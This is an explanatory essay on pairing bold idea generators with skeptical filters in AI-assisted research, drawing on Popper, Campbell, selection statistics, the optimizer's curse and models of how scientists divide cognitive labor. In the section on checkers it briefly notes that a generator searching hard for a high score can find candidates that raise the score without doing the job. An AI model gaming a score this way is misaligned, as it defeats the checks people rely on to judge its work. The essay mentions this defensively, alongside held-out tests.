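# Bold idea generators and skeptical filters in AI-assisted research

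## The question and the parts of a generate-and-filter pipeline

Research involves coming up with ideas and discarding most of them. A human researcher usually does both at once. When AI systems take over part of the work, a lab can separate the two, with one system proposing hypotheses, proofs, programs or experiments in bulk and a separate step deciding which deserve more time. Or the lab can use a system that proposes only ideas it rates as likely to hold up, and do much less sorting afterwards.

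Suppose a lab must choose between two assistants. One makes 100 proposals, of which one is excellent and 99 are worthless. The other makes five proposals, all sound and modest. Which should the lab choose?

It can't say until it knows how much more the excellent idea is worth than a modest one, whether anybody can pick it out of the hundred, how much time and money each check takes, and what happens if a bad idea is accepted. It should also ask where "one in a hundred" comes from. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being excellent, more than a third of batches of 100 will contain no excellent proposal.

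A *generator* is the person or system that proposes candidates. A *filter* is any step that accepts, rejects or ranks them (papers on language models usually call it a verifier). The assistant with 100 proposals is a *bold generator*. Its ideas vary widely in quality, so most fail and a few are very good. The assistant with five is a *conservative generator*, whose ideas are usually sound but seldom exceptional. Boldness here means spread in quality, not a confident tone.

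*Coverage* is the probability that at least one candidate in the batch is correct or, for research ideas, worth having. It doesn't depend on whether anyone then picks that candidate. The filter's *true-positive rate* is the share of good candidates it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of bad candidates it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are good, and it depends on both the generator and the filter.

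If the lab's filter accepts 90% of excellent proposals and 10% of worthless ones, it will probably pass the one excellent proposal out of the 100, along with about ten of the 99 worthless ones. Its precision is then around 8%. In a batch where half the proposals are excellent and half are worthless, the same filter's precision would be 90%. Bold generators lower a filter's precision because so many of their proposals are worthless.

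### Strict filters and discerning filters

People who ask for a "more skeptical" filter may want one that is stricter, so that fewer ideas get through, or one that is better at telling good ideas from bad ones. Only the second change adds information about which ideas are good.

A filter that accepts 5% of proposals at random is extremely strict but useless, because it rejects good and bad ideas at the same rate. The table compares four filters on the same 100 proposals, using rates invented for illustration. The last two rows show one discerning filter at two acceptance thresholds.

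| Filter | Accepts the excellent idea | Accepts each worthless idea | Ideas accepted, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, no discernment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 1% |
| Strict, no discernment | 5% | 5% | 5 | 1% |
| Discerning, lower bar | 90% | 10% | 10.8 | 8% |
| Discerning, higher bar | 60% | 1% | 1.6 | 38% |

Raising a filter's bar increases the share of good ideas among those that survive only if the filter can tell good ideas from bad ones. Otherwise, moving the bar changes how many ideas survive but not their quality. Even a discerning filter rejects excellent ideas more often when the bar is higher, so whether to raise it depends on how many resources the lab would waste on following up a bad idea.

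If we ignore the cost of follow-up and assume the lab can use all five modest ideas, the bold assistant is the better choice with the discerning filter at its higher bar when the excellent idea is worth more than about eight modest ones. With the strict filter that has no discernment, the excellent idea would have to be worth more than a hundred. The assistants are the same in both cases and both filters are severe, so the difference comes from the filter's discernment.

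### Three kinds of filter

A *checker* applies a mechanical test. A proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line. A scoring program runs candidate code and measures the result, which is how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, sorts its candidates. Such a test often takes seconds or minutes and costs little, so a lab can tolerate thousands of bad candidates. A checker rarely makes mistakes on the exact question its test encodes, but the test may not capture what the researchers intended. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. A generator that searches hard for a high score may also find candidates that raise the score without doing the job, so careful teams keep a *held-out test* that is never used in the generator's search.

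A *judge* gives an opinion, which can take a language model seconds, an expert hours, and a grant panel months. Most research needs judges because they can assess questions that nobody has written a test for, such as whether a problem matters. But they are less reliable than tests, and they can make *correlated errors*. For example, if ten copies of one model share a blind spot, a lab that polls all ten gets the same wrong answer from each.

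A *physical experiment* tests the idea against the world. It can take days or years and uses up materials, and a lab can run only so many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why even Popper, a philosopher who built his account of science on refutation, did not treat an experiment's result as final. Observational bias and measurement error can make a sound theory look refuted, so in practice one conflicting result is never enough to reject it. Every experiment also depends on human judgment, because testing stops when researchers agree to accept some report of what happened. Popper compared that agreement to a jury's verdict, which a later court can quash.

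Labs can chain filters, starting with those that use the fewest resources. Popper's procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, follows this pattern. The scientist looks for contradictions inside the theory, then asks whether it makes empirical claims at all, then compares it with existing theories, and only then tests its predictions. This order saves resources on ideas that fail early, but a mistaken early rejection is usually final because the idea never reaches the later filters.

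### Popper, Campbell, and babble and prune

The case for guessing freely and rejecting harshly is much older than language models. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1962) described scientific theories as inventions, "conjectures boldly put forward for trial", that scientists discard if they clash with observation. He thought there was no more rational way to try to explain an unknown world. He also reversed the usual preference for probable theories. A theory that rules out a great deal is improbable, but it is valuable because observations could show it to be false in many ways. On this view, a conservative generator tends to be right because its ideas rule out so little.

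Trial and error needs more than a large number of ideas. In *Was ist Dialektik?*, the German version of an essay on dialectic, Popper (1940) wrote that its success depends on having enough theories, including ingenious ones, on the theories differing sufficiently from one another, and on sufficiently hard tests. A hundred rewordings of one idea barely meet the demand for numbers and meet none of the other requirements. Even when all three conditions hold, he expected the fittest theory to survive only with some luck. He also saw value in stubbornness, because a scientist who accepts defeat too easily may never find out that the theory was very nearly right. This warning about false rejections is at odds with the popular picture of Popper as an advocate of ruthless filters.

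The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar view in 1960 and called it blind variation and selective retention. The word "blind" has caused trouble ever since, and Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he added to it by once equating blind with random, which Campbell never did. An idea is blind to the extent that its creator doesn't know beforehand whether it will work, so even a methodical search through every option can be blind.

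Simonton's updated version puts this into numbers, each between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that an idea comes to mind straight away, *u* its usefulness, and *v* how well its creator knew that usefulness in advance. Then

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

and the opposite of blindness, "sightedness", is *p* × *u* × *v*. An idea with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.41. The formula for solving quadratic equations is close to perfectly sighted for a mathematician: it comes to mind at once, it works, and everyone knows that it works. It needs no filter, and using it isn't creative. When Simonton simulated 10,000 combinations of the three numbers, the least sighted ones included the most creative and also showed the widest spread in creativity, so that somebody has to sort them.

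The simulation is weaker support for pairing a bold generator with a filter than it appears, because it only draws out what the definitions already contain. If surprise is part of what "creative" means, then by definition nobody knew in advance that the creative ideas would work. In *Without Miracles*, a book sympathetic to Campbell, Cziko (1995) grants that a selection theory of knowledge can look true by definition, but adds that one can also state it in a form that could fail. Simonton tries to state it that way. He predicts that creators will produce many useless attempts for each success, and that their later attempts will not be steadily better than their earlier ones. If highly creative people typically got their best idea on the first try, the theory would be false for them. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* fit the prediction, but as Simonton says, single cases can't confirm it.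 The large, representative sample of creative episodes that could confirm it does not yet exist.

Gabora (2013) reads the same sketches differently, arguing that each one changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so they never form a pool to select from. This objection is serious when a researcher or AI agent revises its goals as it works, but much weaker when a lab draws a hundred independent samples from one model and scores them all by the same rule.

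A more recent version comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, where "babble and prune" has become a stock phrase. *More Babble* (alkjash, 2018) recommends using a weak rule of thumb to generate far more possibilities than necessary, then a strong one to select among them. In its example, a Scrabble player with the letters JRKAXN sees an open M on the board and tries MAJR, MRAJ, MRAN and MARN before finding MARK. It describes babble as a random walk through a web of connected words and ideas, weighted towards some connections and restarted now and then. LessWrong's entry on the phrase warns against judging ideas too early and against never judging them.

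A reader commenting under *More Babble* argued that something closer to pattern matching must guide useful babble, because there are far too many possible ideas for random generation to land on a reasonable one. Another reader proposed that the ideas the filter lets through gradually retrain the generator, until it produces good candidates with little filtering. The post's author liked that idea.

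*Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) gives Campbell's general answer to the objection. A process that reliably meets some requirement does so through selection, luck or prior guidance, and prior guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection. A well-aimed guess is therefore consistent with the theory and shows only that some of the filtering happened earlier. Language models fit this description well. People wrote, edited and kept the text the models learned from, and developers then rewarded some outputs over others, so nothing a model proposes is blind in the way a genetic mutation is.

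The choice between the two assistants is therefore a matter of degree. A lab decides how much filtering to build into the generator and how much to do afterwards. Building it in saves the work of checking hopeless candidates, but it also hides any mistakes, because a good idea that the generator has learned to avoid never appears on a list of rejects.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Questions like the one about the two assistants can be answered exactly with the statistics of selection, but the spread of quality and the filter's error rates have to come from elsewhere. Formal models of scientific communities cover questions that go beyond a single lab, such as how a field should divide bold and cautious work among its members, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about how scientists behave.

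Records of grants, peer review and publication come from real research with real stakes, but they contain little about how rejected ideas would have turned out. A project that never got funding often never happened, so it is hard to tell whether rejecting it was a mistake.

In experiments with AI, researchers can count both kinds of error when the problems have known answers, and can vary the number of candidates while holding everything else fixed. However, problems with known answers don't closely resemble research. Experiments on untested ideas come closer, but someone has to carry out the ideas before anyone knows whether the judges were right. Deployed discovery systems show what the whole pipeline can do, though a list of discoveries means little without a count of the failures and a measure of the effort spent on checking.

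Alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is the hardest case to draw conclusions about from any of this. Some of the work can be scored, and experiments with AI agents can show how a generator and a filter perform on it. For much of the rest, the only filter available today is a judge, and researchers disagree about how much to trust judges.

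## What the statistics of selection predict

Suppose a lab's filter scores every idea, and the lab pursues the one with the highest score. That idea's likely quality depends on how good the generator's ideas are on average, how widely they vary in quality, how many there are, and how closely the filter's scores follow real quality. The same arithmetic applies whether the filter is a language model ranking research proposals or a brainstorming group voting for its favorite.

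### Picking the top-scoring idea

Let the quality of ideas follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A bold generator has a large *s*. Let *r* be the correlation between the filter's score and the idea's real quality, so that *r* = 1 means a perfect ranking and *r* = 0 means guesswork. If the generator produces *N* independent ideas, the expected quality of the top scorer is

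*m* + *r* × *s* × *e*(*N*)

where *e*(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026) give a short proof in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a paper about rewarding AI systems for sound reasoning. They measure quality and score in standard deviations from their means, and split each idea's quality into *r* times its score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Because the lab chooses by score alone, the remainder of the chosen idea averages zero. The winning score averages *e*(*N*), so the chosen idea's expected quality is *r* × *e*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean.

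Because *r* and *s* multiply each other, a wider spread of ideas doesn't help without a filter. If *r* is zero, the lab gets an average idea no matter how many candidates it has or how wild they are.

In the next example, the lab has two generators. The conservative one's ideas have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bold one's ideas are worse on average, with a mean of −1, but their standard deviation is 2. The table shows the expected quality of each generator's top-scoring idea, with the bold generator's figure first.

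| Filter's correlation | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.38 v 0.31 | 0.00 v 0.50 | 0.30 v 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 v 0.77 | 1.51 v 1.25 | 2.24 v 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 v 1.38 | 3.51 v 2.26 | 4.83 v 2.92 |

The bold generator does better when *r* × *e*(*N*) is more than 1, so the filter's correlation *r* must be above about 0.65 with ten ideas, 0.40 with 100 and 0.31 with 1,000. For other pairs of generators, the minimum correlation is the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations, then divided by *e*(*N*).

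Generating more ideas can make up for a weak filter, but it takes many more. A filter with a correlation of 0.5 needs roughly 570 ideas to match what a perfect filter gets from ten. Reddy and Karmakar also derive a shortcut, *N* raised to the power 1/*r*², which gives 10,000 in this case. They warn that the shortcut holds only for very large *N* and that at practical sizes it can overstate the number of ideas needed by a factor of up to 24.

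### How good a judge has to be

Researchers can rarely measure a judge's correlation with true quality directly. It is easier to show the judge two ideas and record how often it prefers the better one. If that pairwise accuracy is *A*, then

*r* = sin(π(*A* − ½))

with the angle in radians. To see why, take two ideas at random. The difference in their quality and the difference in their scores are both normal, with correlation *r*, and the judge gets the pair right when the two differences have the same sign. For normal variables that happens with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Setting this equal to *A* and solving for *r* gives the formula.

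An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, 70% to 0.59 and 80% to 0.81. In the example above, the bold generator needs a judge that orders about 73% of pairs correctly if there are ten ideas, 63% if there are 100, and only 60% if there are 1,000.

The figure is that low only under strong assumptions. Quality and score have to be jointly normal, and the test pairs have to be random draws from the same pool that the lab will choose from. A test built from easy pairs makes the judge look better than it will be in use. The idea labeled better in each pair also has to be the better one. If the labels are a fallible expert's opinion, some of the judge's apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels.

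Even a fair pairwise test measures accuracy across the whole range of quality, while the lab needs to identify the best ideas. A judge could reliably separate hopeless ideas from mediocre ones but be unable to tell good ideas from great ones. Reddy and Karmakar found that the normal model can overestimate or underestimate a filter's value. In a toy programming task, a filter with a measured correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 0.32 of a perfect filter's value with 4,096 candidates, where the formula implies half. Language-model judges with a correlation of 0.12 delivered 0.74 of a perfect filter's value with 32 candidates.

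To reduce the error, they estimated the correlation from ranks instead of raw scores, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which idea comes first. They then simulated the selection with the real distribution of quality. For the language-model judges, this brought the median error down to about 4%.

The comparison so far has used the same *r* for both generators, which underrates the bold one. Suppose the filter's score is an idea's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The score then has a correlation of only 0.45 with quality for the conservative generator's ideas, but 0.71 for the bold generator's, because the bold generator's ideas differ more in quality and are easier to tell apart. With ten candidates, the bold generator's pick has an expected quality of 1.18, compared with 0.69 for the conservative generator's. If the correlation were 0.45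 for both, the bold generator's pick would have the lower expected quality. With equal noise and ten candidates, the bold generator stays ahead until the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 4.

The noise may be greater for the bold generator's ideas, though, because a judge has seen plenty of ideas like the conservative generator's and perhaps none like the bold one's. In the same example, with ten candidates, the bold generator loses its lead if the noise on its ideas is about 3 instead of 2. A lab that wants to know which effect is larger has to measure its filter separately on each generator's output.

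### An experiment with brainstorming groups

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, designed an experiment around the number of ideas a group generates, the mean and variance of their quality, and the group's ability to discern the best ones. They judged groups by their best ideas, whereas most research on brainstorming had counted ideas or averaged their quality.

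The subjects were 44 students from a product design course, who worked in groups of four to invent products for sports or student rooms. Everyone tried both working as a group for 30 minutes and working alone for ten minutes before 20 minutes as a group. Each group finished by agreeing on its five best ideas. A separate panel of 41 business students rated the business value of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product.

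Groups whose members started alone produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that stayed together throughout. Their average idea was slightly better (4.79 against 4.52 for business value), and the gap was much larger for the best five ideas by the panel's ratings, which averaged 6.03 against 5.18.

When the groups chose their best ideas, the advantage of starting alone disappeared on business value. The five ideas that groups picked averaged 4.63 when members had started alone and 4.77 when they hadn't, not a significant difference. The picks from groups whose members had started alone were no better than the average of all the ideas those groups had produced. On customers' intent to buy, however, about a third of the advantage remained after selection.

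This is because the groups were bad filters. The rank correlation between the groups' ranking of their ideas and the raters' was between 0.16 and 0.18 when members had started alone, and about half that otherwise. At a correlation of 0.18, the ranking formula predicts that the top pick from 28 ideas will be only about a third of a standard deviation above average. Individuals ranked their own ideas more accurately before the discussion than the groups did afterwards, so the discussion seems to have made the filter worse.

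This is good evidence that a weak filter can waste the advantage of a better generator, but weak evidence about boldness, because the variance in quality didn't differ reliably between the two arrangements. The claim that variance helps comes from Girotra and colleagues' theory, not their data. Nobody made or sold the products, so "quality" here means a large panel's opinion of them.

### Accepting or rejecting

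Many filters, such as proof checkers, accept or reject candidates without ranking them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates how often a lab with such a filter ends up with a correct candidate when it picks at random from those accepted.

The symbols need new meanings here. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is correct. Let *a* be the probability that a candidate is correct and the filter accepts it, which is *p* times the true-positive rate. Let *s*, no longer a standard deviation, be the probability that the filter accepts a candidate at all. It equals *a* plus (1 − *p*) times the false-positive rate. The probability of ending up with a correct candidate after *N* tries is then

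*S*(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the filter's precision, and the second is the probability that the filter accepts at least one of the *N* candidates. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same, so no number of candidates can raise the success rate above *a*/*s*.

Suppose a filter accepts 90% of correct ideas and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of the conservative generator's ideas are correct, the lab's chance of picking a correct idea is at most 82%, and the filter accepts 0.22 wrong ideas for each correct one. If 1% of the bold generator's ideas are correct, that chance is at most 15%, with 5.5 wrong ideas accepted for each correct one. After 100 tries, the bold generator has a 63% chance of having produced at least one correct idea, but the lab has only a 15% chance of picking one.

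More searching stops being useful long before that. This filter accepts about one in 17 of the bold generator's ideas. Once it has accepted one, testing more can't raise the chance that a random pick from the accepted ideas is right.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.0001, which is plausible for a mechanical checker on the exact question it encodes, the bold generator's ceiling rises to 99%. Getting close to that takes several hundred candidates because correct ideas are still rare, but the lab can trust the candidates that pass.

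Iyengar also gives a bound that is useful for rough planning. Compared with a filter that has the same true-positive rate but never accepts a wrong candidate, the loss is at most *N* times the false-positive rate. With a rate of 0.0001 and 100 candidates, false acceptances cause a loss of at most one percentage point. With a rate of 0.05, the bound is five points after one candidate and ten after two.

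The bold generator never outperforms the conservative one in these examples. If all correct ideas are equally valuable, the generator with more of them is always better, and a good filter only narrows the gap. The bold generator is better only if its correct ideas are worth more. With the weaker filter and no limit on candidates, a correct bold idea has to be worth more than about 5.3 times as much as a correct conservative one, which is the ratio of the two ceilings. With the stronger filter, 1% more is enough.

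### What checks and mistakes cost

Those figures treat checking as free and a wrong idea as harmless. Suppose instead that the lab acts on every idea its filter accepts, that generating and checking a candidate costs *c*, and that acting on a wrong idea costs *L*. The search pays for itself only if a correct idea is worth more than

*L* × (wrong ideas accepted per correct one) + *c*/*a*

A correct idea from the bold generator with the weaker filter has to be worth more than 5.5*L* + 111*c*, where *L* is the loss from each wrong idea and *c* is the work each check takes. For the conservative generator, the threshold is 0.22*L* + 5.6*c*. If each check takes a day and each wrong idea wastes a month, the thresholds are about 276 days of work for a bold idea and 12 days for a conservative one.

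Lowering the filter's false-positive rate to 0.0001 reduces the bold generator's figure to 111 days, nearly all of it spent on checking. A stricter or more discerning filter can eliminate the time lost to mistakes, but only faster checks or a better generator can reduce the time spent checking a hundred bad ideas for every good one.

The answer also depends heavily on *L*. A false-positive rate of 5% may be fine if a wrong idea wastes an afternoon, but may be too high if a company builds the idea into a widely used product.

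### Validity against volume in drug discovery

The pharmaceutical industry gained many more drug candidates and cheaper ways to test them, but it got fewer new drugs for its money. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Over part of that time, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automated screening cut the cost of testing them tenfold.

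Their explanation is a statistical model in which a lab tests candidate drugs on a stand-in for human patients, such as a cell culture or an animal, and advances only the top scorers. The correlation between the stand-in's results and the eventual results in people, which they call predictive validity, plays the role of *r* above. They varied the validity and the number of candidates, and measured what share of the selected drugs would work in people.

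When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often increased that share more than screening ten times as many molecules, and it could sometimes offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. Scannell and Bosley suspect that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise, if they could measure it at all. They also found that screening more molecules helps a great deal when validity is high but achieves almost nothing when it is very low.

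The ranking formula gives a similar but less one-sided tradeoff between improving the filter and generating more ideas. With 100 ideas from the bold generator and a filter correlation of 0.3, raising the correlation to 0.4 adds 0.50 to the expected quality of the pick, while generating ten times as many ideas adds 0.44. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, generating ten times as many ideas adds 0.73, while raising the correlation by 0.1 still adds 0.50. So a lab with a poor filter should usually improve the filter first, while a lab with a decent one may do better to generate more ideas. The drug figures favor the filter more strongly because they measure the share of selected candidates that clear a very high bar, rather than the expected quality of the pick.

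Drug companies use several filters in a row. Each one multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, so a filter with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 improves the ratio 18-fold. Starting from one good candidate for every 99 bad ones, two such filters would raise precision to about 77% but reject 19% of the good candidates.

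The second filter performs that well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a tenth of the candidates were good and every filter passed its top tenth. A single filter with a 0.9 correlation with the truth had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two filters in a row needed 33 when all the correlations were 0.7, including the one between the filters, and three needed 70 when they were all 0.6. The single filter was also more precise than either chain. A second filter can even lower precision if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the truth.

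Asking one judge the same question many times can lower precision, the share of accepted ideas that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts each correct idea 90% of the time. It also accepts each plausible wrong idea 80% of the time, and almost never accepts other wrong ideas. If 6% of wrong ideas are plausible, its overall false-positive rate is about 5%. When the lab asks many times and takes the majority verdict, it ends up accepting every correct idea and every plausible wrong one. If 1% of ideas are correct, precision falls from 15.4% to 14.4%. According to Iyengar, repeated checks lower precision exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

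Scannell and Bosley propose that drug research got less efficient because diseases with highly predictive animal or laboratory models soon get treatments, and research moves on to diseases whose models are worse. This fits their arithmetic, but it is a hypothesis. They had no historical record of how the models' validity had changed, and they say that estimates of it can be educated guesses at best.

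### The winner's score is too high

The top-scoring idea's score is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the scores are right on average. An idea can score highest because it is good or because the filter overrated it, and choosing the highest score favors both. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then too high by 0.85 on average. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook's figure of about 2 for 30 options.

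Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to the simulation. When the options' true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

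The lab may still have chosen well. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of a choice's value, and that the choice itself may be fine. If every idea has the same prior and the same amount of noise, correcting the scores doesn't change the rankings.

This changes when some scores are noisier than others, as they may well be for bold ideas. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others have labels that can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of those labels is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box labeled 60 yields 45 coins instead of 50.

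Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the lab believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If a score is quality plus normal noise, the best estimate of an idea's quality is

*m* + *r*² × (score − *m*)

where *m* and *r* again belong to the generator that produced the idea. Suppose one idea from each generator scores 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for the conservative idea and 4 for the bold one. In both cases *r*² is 0.2. The conservative idea's expected quality is 0.6 and the bold idea's is −0.2, despite the identical scores.

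The correction can be large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for both generators and the lab picks the best of 100 ideas, the bold generator's winner will have an average score of 6.1 and an average quality of 2.5. The conservative generator's winner will have an average score of 5.6 and an average quality of 1.1. The bold generator is still the right choice, but anyone who budgets based on its winner's score will expect, on average, more than twice the quality they get.

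Several readers of Muehlhauser's post asked where the prior should come from. A lab that has followed up many ideas of the same kind can use its own record. A lab entering a new field has to guess, and a guess that is too pessimistic will make it discount good ideas too heavily. An easier option is to score the winner again on a held-out test, because the new score played no part in choosing the winner and so isn't inflated by selection.

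### Fat tails and near-duplicates

If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, conservative generators have an advantage, because extreme ideas are so rare that going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected best by only 30%. But in some fields the distribution may have a fat upper tail, with a few ideas worth hundreds of times as much as a typical good one.

In an appendix, Girotra and colleagues use a family of distributions whose shape parameter, ξ, controls the weight of the tail. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds a fixed amount to the expected quality of the best idea at ξ = 0, and roughly triples that quality at ξ = 0.5. Cutting off a generator's strangest ideas loses little in the first case and most of the value in the second. The standard deviation is a poor guide to boldness here because two generators with the same standard deviation can have very different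 tails.

Fat tails in quality also make filtering easier, because the best idea is so much better than the rest that moderate noise can't hide it. Fat tails in the filter's errors make filtering harder. If a usually sensible judge gives one idea in a thousand a perfect score for no reason, this hardly matters with ten candidates. But among 10,000, about ten will get such scores, and the lab will probably pick one of them, which on average will be an average idea. The basic formula doesn't capture this effect, because in it adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the idea chosen.

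Reddy and Karmakar produced a decline of this kind in a toy programming task. One filter ran each candidate program and counted the test cases it passed. The other used only surface features, such as which instructions appeared and how often. As the number of candidates rose to 2,048, the first filter's choices went from passing 8% of the test cases to 83%. The second filter's choices improved up to about 512 candidates, then fell back to 10%. In a larger version of the task, the second filter's choices leveled off instead of getting worse.

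Correlated ideas also weaken the bold generator. If every pair of ideas in a batch has a correlation of *c* in quality, the whole batch tends to be good or bad together, and the filter can select only on the differences within it. Even a perfect filter's gain is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.5, 100 ideas give about the same gain as 16 independent ones, and at *c* = 0.75 they give about the same gain as six.

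The same weakness appears when answers are either correct or incorrect. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model released in 2024, succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 math problems. If every problem were equally hard, coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, would be 96% after ten attempts. It was actually 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, even with many attempts. A lab that estimates coverage from an average success rate will therefore overestimate the benefit of repeated sampling.

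Adding a second generator may help, but Iyengar shows that the benefit depends on whether it does better than the first on the problems the first still fails after all its attempts, not on its average success rate. A model that fails on the same problems may add little even if it is stronger overall, and a weaker model that fails on different ones can be worth adding.

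## Models of how scientists share out bold and cautious work

The calculations so far were for one lab choosing between two generators. A whole field, or a lab running hundreds of AI agents, can use both, with some members taking the safe approach and others pursuing long shots. Philosophers of science have modeled how a community should divide this work and whether scientists would divide it that way on their own.

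### Kitcher's two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so every chemist, being rational, uses it, and the problem remains unsolved.

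The trouble is that each extra person on a method helps less than the one before. In Kitcher's simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two. With *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on the stronger method is

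*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. The formula gives 11.7, so 12 chemists should use crystallography and eight should build models. Their chance of finding the structure is 78.5%, compared with 58.9% if all 20 use crystallography. The twentieth crystallographer would add about 0.2 percentage points, while the first model-builder would add 5.4. In a group of four or fewer, everyone should use crystallography, because each additional crystallographer still adds more than the first model-builder would.

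Here both methods lead to the same molecule, and it makes sense for some people to work on the weaker one only because the stronger one already has plenty. In the earlier examples, a bold generator was useful because its best ideas were more valuable.

Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists might produce that split, whereas chemists who each back the likeliest method never will. Suppose they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then offers each chemist a smaller chance of the prize, so some leave it. In the example, the prize-seekers settle at 15 on one method and five on the other, which gives the community a 76.0% chance of success, close to the best possible.

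Self-interest doesn't always divide the work well. If a method is nearly useless until a critical mass of people adopt it, nobody gains by switching to it alone, so everyone in a large community can get stuck on the favored method. Kitcher thinks lab directors can help, because a director who changes course takes a whole team along. Stubbornness can help too, and he credits the geologist Alexander du Toit for continuing to develop the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents.

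In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applied this kind of reasoning to how science gives out credit. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the prestige, and rivals get little or nothing, however close they were. Strevens treats the rule as a way to spread resources across research programs so that society benefits most. It suits races such as the one for the structure of DNA, where a second discovery is of little use. A scientist choosing a program must weigh its chance of success against the number of people already working on it, so a program that is less likely to succeed can be better for the scientist's career if few others are pursuing it.

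Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this defense of the priority rule assumes that findings replicate, even though the rule discourages the skeptical work of checking whether they do. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the rule rewards scientists fairly, given how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community.

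A lab running AI agents can assign them to methods directly, so it doesn't need prizes. But it has to estimate *p* and *k*, and for a new research problem those estimates are guesses.

### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists who don't know the odds in advance and have to learn by exploring. The simulated scientists move on a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose edges wrap around. Each square is one approach to a research topic, a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. A square's height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat part.

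Some scientists in the model, called controls, ignore everyone else. They climb when they find a slope, and when they don't, they occasionally set off in a new direction.

A follower looks at the eight squares around its own. If somebody has already visited a higher one, the follower moves there. If the visited squares are no higher, it tries an unvisited one, or stops if there are none. If nobody has visited any of the eight, it picks one at random.

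Mavericks avoid spots that have already been visited. After any step that didn't take them downhill, they move to a random unvisited neighboring spot. If all eight neighboring spots have been visited, they move to a higher one if there is one, and otherwise stop. After a downhill step, they go back and turn in a random direction.

The mavericks did much better than the other groups. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but needed about 6,000 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. A group of 400 followers discovered 17% of the worthwhile squares in 1,000 rounds, while 400 mavericks discovered 90% in 200 rounds.

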